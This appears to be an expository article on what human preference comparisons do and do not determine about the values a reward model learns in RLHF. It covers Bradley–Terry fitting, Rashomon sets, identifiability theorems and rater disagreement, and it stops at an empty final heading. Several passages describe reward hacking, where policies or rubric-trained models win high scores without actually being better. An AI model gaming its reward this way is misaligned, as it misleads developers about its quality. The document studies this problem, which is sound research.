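# What human preference data determines about intended values, and what it leaves open

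## Preference data, reward models and equally good fits

A preference dataset consists of records, each with a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a rater preferred. Developers of language models use these records to train for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as a kind tone or clarity. They first fit a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a numerical score, so that its scores agree with the raters' choices. Then they train or select a policy, the model that writes the responses, to score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

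Developers hope the policy will serve people's intended values, meaning what people would want the system to pursue, as distinct from the choices they recorded. The weak step is fitting the reward model, because many different reward models fit the same dataset about equally well but can give quite different scores to responses that no rater saw. Something as arbitrary as a random seed may determine which one a developer gets.

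### From one record to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries over responses from 21 language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response.

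The chosen response is correct, since Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018. It is also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. The record includes the choice but not the reason for it, so a reward model that gives points for length fits this record just as well as one that gives points for accuracy.

Much of what the rater thought is lost even earlier. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's course on RLHF, describes scales on which raters mark how much better one response is. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while other interfaces offer five points with a neutral middle. Almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

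To turn those choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The chance that a rater prefers y to another response y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Raters can therefore contradict one another, or themselves, and still fit the model, because it gives both choices a substantial probability when the scores are close.

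Fitting means choosing r so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Equivalently, it means minimising the average log-loss over the n records:

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A record adds 0.13 to the sum if the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two points. In practice the reward model is a language model. Developers take a pretrained one and replace its output layer with a small "head" that produces a single number. If they train only the head, they are doing logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' lists of features, each of which has 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B. Usually they train the rest of the network as well.

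### What a policy does with the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which needs no further training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Pushed without restraint, the policy can drift a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The policy π then maximises

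expected r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With τ = 1, a two-point lead in score multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 7. With τ = 0.5 it multiplies them by about 55. So the size of the gaps matters to this kind of training, as well as the order.

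Both methods search for high-scoring responses, so they also find responses that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking occurs when a policy reaches high scores without being better by the intended standard. Liu and colleagues describe the result as text that people find repetitive, padded or stylistically exaggerated. They trace the problem partly to a change in the distribution of responses. Developers fit the reward model to one distribution, and the policy then starts to produce another, including responses that were rare or absent in the dataset. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the old distribution does not guarantee accuracy on the new one. Raising n in best-of-n selection can make the problem worse, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates.

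Preference data are no longer the only main source of reward. In mathematics and programming, developers can use checkable rewards, where a program compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable but narrow, and preference-based ones as broadly applicable but sometimes opaque. For open-ended tasks, many developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model assesses a response against each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics as a third main source of reward, beside human feedback and checkable rewards. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks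 and trained the policy itself to judge responses against rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations.

Some of these newer systems still depend on human comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a pairwise preference dataset to train both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it. Rubric scores can also differ from what people wanted them to measure. In an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The rest of the argument concerns reward models in the original sense, but a judge trained on a limited number of human verdicts has much the same problem.

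### Many models, one dataset

Statisticians knew that very different models can fit the same data about equally well long before anyone fitted a reward model. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. In his simplest example, a regression may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the resulting equations can have errors within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations that had almost no variables in common and would lead an analyst to different conclusions about which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

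Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the observation into a definition. Pick a class of models F, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss is at most ε above the reference model's. For reward models that reads

R(ε) = { r in F : L(r) ≤ L(r_ref) + ε },

where L is the log-loss above and r_ref is the best model found, or the one in use. Fisher and colleagues give one version for the expected loss over a whole population and another for the loss on the sample at hand. Some later work, such as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), measures the loss on test data instead. That seems the better choice for large neural networks, which can memorise their training records.

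A small ε tightly limits the average loss but only loosely limits the loss on any particular pair. Turning a two-point lead for the chosen response into a two-point deficit adds exactly 2 to the summed loss. With 10,000 recorded pairs and a tolerance of 0.01, a sufficiently flexible model could therefore reverse 50 such pairs and still belong to the set. Reversing a pair outside the dataset does not change the loss.

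Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, suggest making ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in deployment. A small difference in training error is a poor reason to rule a model out, since the model with slightly higher error may well do better on new data. The situation that matters most here is what they call predictive multiplicity, in which models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same case. It can occur even when ε is zero. In their example, 100 points sit at the four corners of a square, 25 to a corner, with positive cases on one diagonal and negative cases on the other. A straight line can classify at most three corners correctly. Four different lines achieve this, each misclassifying a different corner, so all four are 75% accurate, yet no point gets the same prediction from all of them.

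Marx and colleagues count conflicts over the training data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) counts conflicts on any input, and reward models need this wider definition. If the chosen response in every record was both more accurate and longer, a model that scores accuracy and a model that scores length could rank every recorded pair identically. They would still disagree about a short true answer and a long false one. A pair of responses is settled if every model in the Rashomon set ranks it the same way, and disputed otherwise. The short true answer and the long false one are a disputed pair, but the training data would not reveal the dispute.

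Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set of a large neural network, so in practice researchers have an ensemble, a small sample of fitted models often produced by repeating the training with different seeds. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that such a sample captures only the near-optimal models that the chosen training procedures happen to reach. An ensemble can therefore undercount the disputed pairs but not overcount them. If two acceptable models conflict over a pair, the pair is disputed, but if five models agree, a sixth might still have disagreed.

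D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that deep learning training procedures are commonly underspecified, meaning that they can return many models with equivalent held-out performance. This is a problem when those models behave differently on another kind of data. The researchers trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only choices that don't affect held-out performance, such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. The stress test results varied from model to model in every application.

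They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. One image classifier for skin cancer relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict the label, so training for accuracy on those images favoured using it. Models trained on such data share the defect, whereas underspecification produces measurable differences between models.

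### Three ways for intended values to stay open

Even unlimited comparisons would leave some facts about a reward function open. Researchers call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it uniquely, under stated assumptions. Comparisons cannot identify the overall level of the scores, because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no probability. This is harmless, since the ten points also cancel out of best-of-n selection and the penalised training objective. Uncertainty about the size of the score differences matters more, because penalised training responds to that size. Raters may differ in how consistently they follow their own values, which Liu and colleagues allow for by multiplying the score difference by a reliability factor. A careless rater with strong preferences can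 then produce the same choices as a careful one with mild preferences, so the inferred size of the score differences depends on an assumption about the rater.

A more ordinary reason is that the dataset is finite and doesn't cover the case in question. A few hundred comparisons between short true answers and long false ones would distinguish the two models above. This is simple underspecification, and once someone notices the gap, it is clear what data to collect.

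The choices themselves may also be a poor guide to what people value. Lambert compares them with the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1947, which shows that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising a single numerical utility. He argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the interface frames the comparison. On complex questions they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's objection that a choice and a preference are different things. It is also unclear whether paid raters follow their own values or their instructions. Collecting more of the same choices does not solve these problems and may make them worse, because the reward models that fit the data converge on an accurate account of the choices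 rather than of what people value.

Disagreement between models is least useful in that last case. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) study methods for reconciling near-equal models. One method finds regions where two models conflict and corrects the one that fits validation data worse. They note that this does not directly address a bias the models share, because it produces no disagreement. For shared bias, they correct each model against nearby validation labels. With preference data, those labels normally come from the same raters, instructions and interface as the training labels, so the correction would reproduce the bias.

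Cases that the dataset does not cover are more promising to examine, and optimisation also tends to push a policy towards them. If reward models that fit the data equally well already disagree about such responses while the policy still rarely produces them, developers could find the gap in advance and ask people about it. This depends on whether the models disagree there early enough for developers to act, and whether the few models that developers can feasibly train are enough to reveal the disagreement.

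## What unlimited comparisons would determine about a reward function

Suppose raters could compare every pair of responses to every prompt as often as a developer liked. There would be no gaps in coverage and no sampling error, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward function would come from the limits of comparisons themselves. These comparisons would determine the reward function well enough for the usual ways of training a policy, provided that raters choose in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. This result depends heavily on both that assumption and the unlimited number of comparisons.

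### Choice rates and the scores that fit them

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records and do not assume that hidden scores exist. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record contains prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. They define the conditional preference distribution as

ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

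For any pair y and y′, the labels give the share of comparisons that y wins. If raters compared A and B 1,000 times and chose A 730 times, the share is 0.73. The labels contain no other information about preference, however much data a developer collects.

Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these rates only if some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that raters compare. The score is then r(x, y) = log h(x, y). In other words, the odds for each pair must come from one number per response, and three responses are enough to make this impossible. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Each rate implies a score gap of about 1, so A must lead C by about 2, and the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. If raters in fact choose A over C 73% of the time, no scores fit all three rates. The raters need not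 be confused for this to happen, since the majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a general test for whether scores exist. They exist exactly when the log-odds of the choice rates, log(ω/(1 − ω)), add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the example, the loop from A to B to C and back to A adds up to about 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no scores exist.

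Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry scores exist whenever, for each prompt, the chosen response is drawn from one source and the rejected response is drawn independently from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second. Developers can meet this condition with synthetic data by using separate generators for good and bad responses. The scores will measure whatever distinguishes the two generators, including length or tone if they differ in those. Independence fails when someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, so Bradley–Terry scores may suit such datasets poorly.

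### What training returns when no scores fit

Reward model training gives no warning when the rates are inconsistent with any scores. It still returns a reward model, and Pukdee and colleagues work out which one. They show that the average log-loss equals

L(r) = C + Z · E[ KL( ω(y ≻ y′ | x) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) ) ],

where C and Z do not depend on r, and the average E counts each pair in proportion to how often raters compared it. Fitting therefore finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with frequently compared pairs counting for more. Mathematicians call this a KL projection.

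In the example with three rates of 73%, comparing each pair equally often leads to score gaps of about 0.68 between A and B and between B and C. The reward model then wrongly predicts 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C. If raters compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the predictions become 63%, 63% and 74%. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and the scores differ only because raters compared the pairs in different proportions.

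The order of the scores can be wrong too. Xing describes three responses with true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, where some differences are easier to notice than others. In one version, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, so the majority is right about every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. Fitting matches each response's predicted number of wins to its actual number, and B wins 64% of its comparisons because it beats C so often, while A wins only 60%. More data of the same kind would not help, because these scores already assume unlimited data.

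To test the projection result, Pukdee and colleagues built two sets of synthetic preferences over 16 items. One set obeyed the Bradley–Terry model, and the other violated it but had the same projection. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to the same target in both sets. The predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first set and 6.6 in the second.

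How badly real preferences violate the model is harder to tell. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models, and he tested whether one score per model could explain them. Inconsistency around loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where such scores existed and loops came only from sampling noise. A difference that large would be rare by chance (p = 0.008), though the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when he counted ties as half a win for each side. Using scores anyway lost only about 0.003 bits per comparison, and part of that was noise. The votes also pool many visitors and prompts, which can create loops even if each visitor is consistent on each prompt. So a single score per model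 is strictly wrong for these votes but a good approximation. This is weaker evidence about reward models, which score individual responses.

### A separate constant for every prompt

Assume from here on that scores do exist. Comparisons still cannot fix their level, because choice rates depend only on differences between scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if

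r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x),

where f may be any function of the prompt alone, so each prompt can have its own shift. The formula for the best policy under the KL penalty shows why the shift does no harm there. With f(x) included, that policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^((r(x, y) + f(x))/τ) / Σ π_ref(z | x) · e^((r(x, z) + f(x))/τ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses z. The factor e^(f(x)/τ) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels.

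Conversely, the best policy, the reference policy and τ determine the reward as τ · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), apart from a constant for each prompt. This constant is therefore the only part of the reward that has no effect on penalised training, and it is also the only part that comparisons leave undetermined. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this match to train the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

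Scores cannot be meaningfully compared across prompts. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for some tax advice does not mean that the poem is better, because adding five points to every answer about tax would fit the comparisons equally well. For the same reason, comparisons do not support a rule such as "decline to answer if the best response scores below zero". Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but this is a convention and adds no information about what people value.

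Even within a prompt, the rewards of two responses are comparable only if comparisons link them, directly or through a chain. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, adding a constant to the rewards of both A and B fits the data equally well. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar point about whole domains, that a reward model's scores are comparable across them only if comparisons connect similar items or features.

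### When ambiguity does any harm

A developer seldom needs the exact reward function, only a policy or a decision that comes from it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a test of whether a data source determines enough for that purpose. In the test, f(R) is the unlimited data that a reward function R would generate from some source, such as comparisons or demonstrations. The source's invariance partition puts two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, in the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). Data from that source can identify the group that contains the right reward function, but not which member of the group it is.

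Now write g(R) for whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the source if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited ordinary comparisons determine a reward function up to a constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect best-of-n selection or penalised training. They can affect a rule that declines to answer when the best response's reward is below zero, because changing the constant can move that reward across zero.

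Skalse and colleagues also prove that if each of two data sources can separate some reward functions that the other cannot, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. For example, one trustworthy absolute rating per prompt would fix all the constants that comparisons leave open.

### Order and strength of preference

It is tempting to think that perfectly reliable raters would provide the best data. They would in fact provide less information than raters who make mistakes of the right kind. Compare two reward functions for the same three responses:

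| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Second reward function | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Raters who never make a mistake would choose A over B, B over C and A over C under either function, however many times they were asked. But the functions differ on whether to take B for certain or toss a coin between A and C. The coin toss is worth 1 on average, so B is the better choice under the function where it is worth 1.9 and the worse choice under the one where it is worth 0.1.

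Bradley–Terry raters would soon reveal the difference, because they would choose A over B only 52% of the time under the first function but 87% under the second. In this model, people make more mistakes when two responses are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes shows how close the responses are.

The extra information matters for penalised training. If τ = 1 and the reference policy produces the three responses equally often, the trained policy gives B 44% of the time under the first reward function and 12% under the second. A dataset of error-free choices would be enough for best-of-n selection but not for penalised training.

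The test from Skalse and colleagues gives a yes or a no, with no indication of how much harm the ambiguity could do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace it with a number. For each option x that a developer could deploy, they find the largest loss under any reward function that fits the feedback, then choose the option for which this worst case is smallest:

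min over x of max over r of Loss(r, x).

Lazzati and Metelli call the result the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application. With only the two functions in the table, taking B and tossing the coin each risk losing 0.9 compared with the other, so the error-free choices have an uninformativeness of 0.9 for this decision. Bradley–Terry choices would reduce it to zero. They point out that most reward learning methods do neither calculation, and instead pick an arbitrary reward function that fits and optimise it as though it were the true one.

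The information about strength of preference comes entirely from an assumption about how people make mistakes. If raters picked the worse response 10% of the time regardless of how much worse it was, all their choice rates would be 90% or 10%, and even unlimited comparisons would reveal only the order of the responses. A Bradley–Terry fit to a single pair would give a gap of 2.2 points whether the real difference was trivial or enormous. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of the noise. Xing adds that a rate near 50% may mean either that two responses are about equally good or that they differ greatly in a way that raters find hard to see.

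### Comparing behaviour over several steps

So far each response has had a single score. Skalse and colleagues work with a more general setting, the Markov decision process. In each state s, an agent takes an action a, moves to a next state s′, which may be random, and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is a complete run of these steps. Its return G is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Raters compare two trajectories and choose the first over the second with probability σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where β measures how consistently their choices follow the returns.

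Because raters see whole trajectories, they may leave open which step deserves the credit. Potential shaping describes this freedom. Give each state a number Φ(s), with zero for states where the process ends, and change every reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a delivery robot goes from its base to a corridor and then to a kitchen, with γ = 0.9. It earns nothing for reaching the corridor and 10 for reaching the kitchen, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 4 for the corridor and zero elsewhere, the first step earns 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the second earns 10 − 4 = 6. The return is 3.6 + 0.9 × 6, which is still 9. After discounting, the potential added on entering a state cancels with the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only the starting state's potential affects the total, and G′ = G − Φ(s₀). If every starting state has the same potential k, all returns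 fall by k and no comparison between them changes.

Skalse and colleagues use this to state what different kinds of comparison leave open, even with unlimited data. In the table below, a fragment is any stretch of a trajectory, including one of zero steps. A transition is impossible if it has zero probability, and unreachable if the agent can never get to it from a starting state. "Shaping" means potential shaping with the same k at every starting state.

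| Theorem | What raters compare | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Fragments, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards of impossible transitions only; elsewhere R′ = R |
| 3.9 | Whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise | Shaping, so G′ = G − k; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| 3.10 | Fragments, without errors | At least the scale, R′ = cR with c > 0; at most any increasing change R′ = m(R) with m(0) = 0; rewards of impossible transitions |
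| 3.11 | Whole trajectories, without errors | At least shaping and scale, so G′ = cG − k; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| 3.12 | Gambles over whole trajectories, without errors | Exactly shaping and scale, so G′ = cG − k; rewards of unreachable transitions |

The proof that comparisons reveal the absolute level of the reward (Theorem 3.8) depends on asking raters whether a single step is better than no step at all. "No step" has a return of zero, so if raters prefer the step with probability p, its reward must be (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p)). Nobody asks raters of chatbot responses this question, so Theorem 3.9 is closer to what they do.

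The two limits in Theorem 3.10 reflect how much the structure of the task helps determine the reward function. If one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1 + γ, then taking the first action twice has the same return as taking the second once. Raters who never err would be indifferent between the two, which fixes the ratio of the rewards. If a task instead gives a single reward and then nothing, raters can reveal only that the reward is positive, so any positive number would fit.

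In Theorem 3.11, Skalse and colleagues prove only the minimum ambiguity that error-free comparisons of whole trajectories leave, and they know of tasks where these comparisons leave more open than the table shows. In Theorem 3.12, comparing gambles removes that extra ambiguity, for the same reason that the coin toss separated the two reward functions earlier. The remaining ambiguity is that of any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, whose zero point and unit are arbitrary.

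A developer can still find the best policy in a fixed environment from Bradley–Terry comparisons, because shaping does not change which policies are optimal and the agent never receives the rewards of unreachable transitions. Error-free comparisons of fragments are sometimes not enough. They reveal only the order of the fragments, which may not determine the best choice when actions have uncertain results.

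### Moving to a different environment

A reward function is most useful if it still applies when circumstances change. Theorem 4.2 in the same paper rules this out only for data sources that contain no more information than a Q-function, which gives the expected return of taking an action in a state and then following some policy. Demonstrations belong to this class, whether the demonstrator is optimal or makes mistakes of the standard Boltzmann kind.

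A Q-function averages over what might happen next, so different rewards can produce the same value. Suppose an action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal chance. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 10 and −8, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If outcome 1 has a 90% chance in a new environment, the action is worth 1 under the first pair of rewards and 8.2 under the second. Rewards of −125.25 and 127.25 also average 1 in the old environment, but they make the action worth −100 in the new one. By Theorem 4.2, for every state and action whose outcome probabilities differ between the environments, and for any value we choose, some reward function fits the training data and gives that value as the expected reward in the new environment.

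Later work on learning from demonstrations reaches similar conclusions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the theorem for that setting. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that demonstrations from experts in two suitably different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. But if the learned reward makes the experts only approximately optimal, a policy optimized for it can still perform very badly in a third environment.

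Comparisons of trajectories do not have this weakness, because the rater sees which outcome occurred. If both outcomes had a reward of 1, raters would split evenly between trajectories that differ only in their outcome. If outcome 1 had a reward of 10 and outcome 2 a reward of −8, they would almost always choose outcome 1. A change in the probabilities of familiar outcomes therefore causes no problem, and neither does potential shaping as long as the discount stays the same.

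Comparisons cannot determine the rewards for transitions that were impossible or unreachable in training. If a door was locked throughout training, no trajectory passed through it, so the rewards beyond it may take any value without affecting a single comparison. If the door is unlocked in deployment, those arbitrary values start to influence the policy. Skalse and colleagues note that in environments whose reachable states are very different from those in training, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others.

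### How far the results carry over to language models

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the text with that token added. Skalse and colleagues analysed a setting that differs in several details, so their theorems do not apply exactly as stated.

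In plain text generation, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so there is no chance outcome to average over and the ambiguity behind Theorem 4.2 disappears. The ambiguity can return when a model uses a search engine or talks to a user over several turns, because what comes next then depends partly on the search results or the user's replies.

The theorems also assume infinite trajectories and a discount factor below 1, while developers of language models usually apply no discount to responses, which end after finitely many tokens. Potential shaping still doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt x, because with γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end of each response, the added terms sum to −Φ(x) for every response.

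A more consequential difference is that raters compare two responses to the same prompt. Theorem 3.9 covers comparisons between trajectories with different starting states, so all those states must share one constant k. Without comparisons across prompts, Φ(x) can differ for every prompt. This leaves open the same prompt-only constant as before, along with some freedom in how the reward is spread over the tokens.

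That freedom matters if someone wants to know which words contributed to a response's score. Suppose a response has a false claim in its third sentence. One token-level reward subtracts ten points at the claim, and another subtracts them at the last token. If the two rewards' totals match for every complete response, no comparison of complete responses can distinguish them. Rafailov and Hejna's group report that DPO can still assign credit to individual tokens. Their derivation shows that DPO represents the reward in one of the forms that are equivalent under potential shaping. The token-level credit therefore depends partly on that choice of form and partly on the raters' preferences.

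A language model usually gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so in theory no response is unreachable, and accurate choice rates would determine the scores of complete responses up to a constant for each prompt. But the theorem requires those rates for all possible responses, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Pukdee and colleagues' guarantee is more modest and more realistic, since it covers only pairs that have some chance of appearing in the dataset. A rater is very unlikely to have seen a response that the policy would write once in a billion attempts. Until training makes such responses common, the reward model can score them only by generalising from other responses.

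## What comparisons leave open about the people who made them

Suppose a developer knows exactly how often raters choose one response over another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rate determines the difference between the two responses' scores, but not why the raters chose as they did. At a rate of 50%, every rater may be wavering, half of them may firmly prefer each response, or nobody may care. A developer would want to treat these cases differently. Even at a rate of 100%, all the raters could be making the same mistake.

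### One choice rate, many explanations

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly which explanations fit a given rate. They assume that each rater has a stable type z, which covers lasting values, habits and ways of reading the instructions. A rater who sees a pair of responses may prefer the first, prefer the second, or have no strict preference, perhaps because the two seem equal or impossible to compare. The same rater may react differently on another occasion.

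Let a(z) be the chance that a rater of type z has no strict preference. Let m(z) be the chance that the rater prefers the first response minus the chance that they prefer the second. Three numbers then describe the population's reaction to a pair:

- Aggregate preference, μ, is the average of m(z).
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m(z) from one rater to another.
- Non-binary mass, α, is the average of a(z).

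Most preference datasets come from anonymous forced choice, where raters must pick one response and the record does not show who picked it. Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters without a preference toss a fair coin. The first response then wins with probability (1 + μ)/2, so the choice rate reveals μ exactly. The other two numbers can take any values that satisfy

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

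Both upper limits hold because |m(z)| is at most 1 − a(z). Averaging this over raters gives the first limit. For the second, m(z)² is at most |m(z)|, so the average of m(z)² is at most 1 − α, and τ equals that average minus μ². No tighter limits are possible. If all raters are alike, τ is zero. If each rater either always prefers the first response, always prefers the second, or never has a preference, τ reaches its maximum. Mixing these populations gives every value in between.

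If raters choose A over B 70% of the time, μ is 0.4. Perhaps 70% of them always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, which gives τ = 0.84 and α = 0. Perhaps each rater prefers A on 70% of occasions, which gives τ = 0 and α = 0. Perhaps 40% always prefer A, while the other 60% have no preference and split evenly when forced to choose, which gives τ = 0.24 and α = 0.6.

The range is widest when the choices split evenly. These three populations all produce a rate of 50%:

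| Population | τ | α | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer each response | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If everyone wavers, the developer can average out the noise. If people are stably split, the developer has a reason to give different people different responses. If nobody has a preference, the developer might ask a better question or leave the pair out. The developer cannot make this decision from forced choices alone, because when two populations have the same choice rates, any test based only on those choices will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

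### Asking twice and letting raters abstain

The developer can measure persistent disagreement by putting some questions to the same rater twice, as the last two columns of the table show. Two different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, while one rater who answers the same question twice gives different answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. The difference, τ/2, measures the persistent disagreement.

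In the 70% example, two different raters disagree 42% of the time. If raters contradict themselves 12% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points and τ is 0.6. The limits above then imply that α is at most 0.24. An abstain button measures α directly, as the share of raters who use it. Together, repeats and abstention determine all three numbers.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated data. They created pairs that called for averaging, personalising or asking further questions, and gave all three kinds the same forced-choice rates. With 512 forced choices per pair, a rule that used only those choices told the kinds apart little better than chance. A combined rule identified all three reliably when it also had up to 64 repeated questions and 64 answers with an abstain option. However, the simulated raters obeyed the theory's assumptions, and real ones may not. People who remember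 their first answer may repeat it, which makes τ look larger than it is. If raters without a preference tend to pick the longer response instead of choosing at random, even μ reflects habit as well as preference.

A large τ also doesn't prove that people have different values. Two raters may read an ambiguous instruction differently every time they see it, and real disagreements often have causes like this. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had rated each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside cases where nobody felt strongly. The researchers then looked for causes in samples of these disagreements and often found more than one. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled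 disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which some raters may have missed or minded less, played a part in 14% and 24%.

Standard reward models barely reflected these disagreements. When the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model on the majority labels in MultiPref, it gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 79% where raters agreed and 80% where they disagreed. Training on every individual label lowered both figures to about 66%. Forced choices do reveal how evenly raters split, given enough answers on the same pair, so the models failed to learn something that such data can determine. This differs from the problem that Saravanan and colleagues describe.

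### What a single score does with different people

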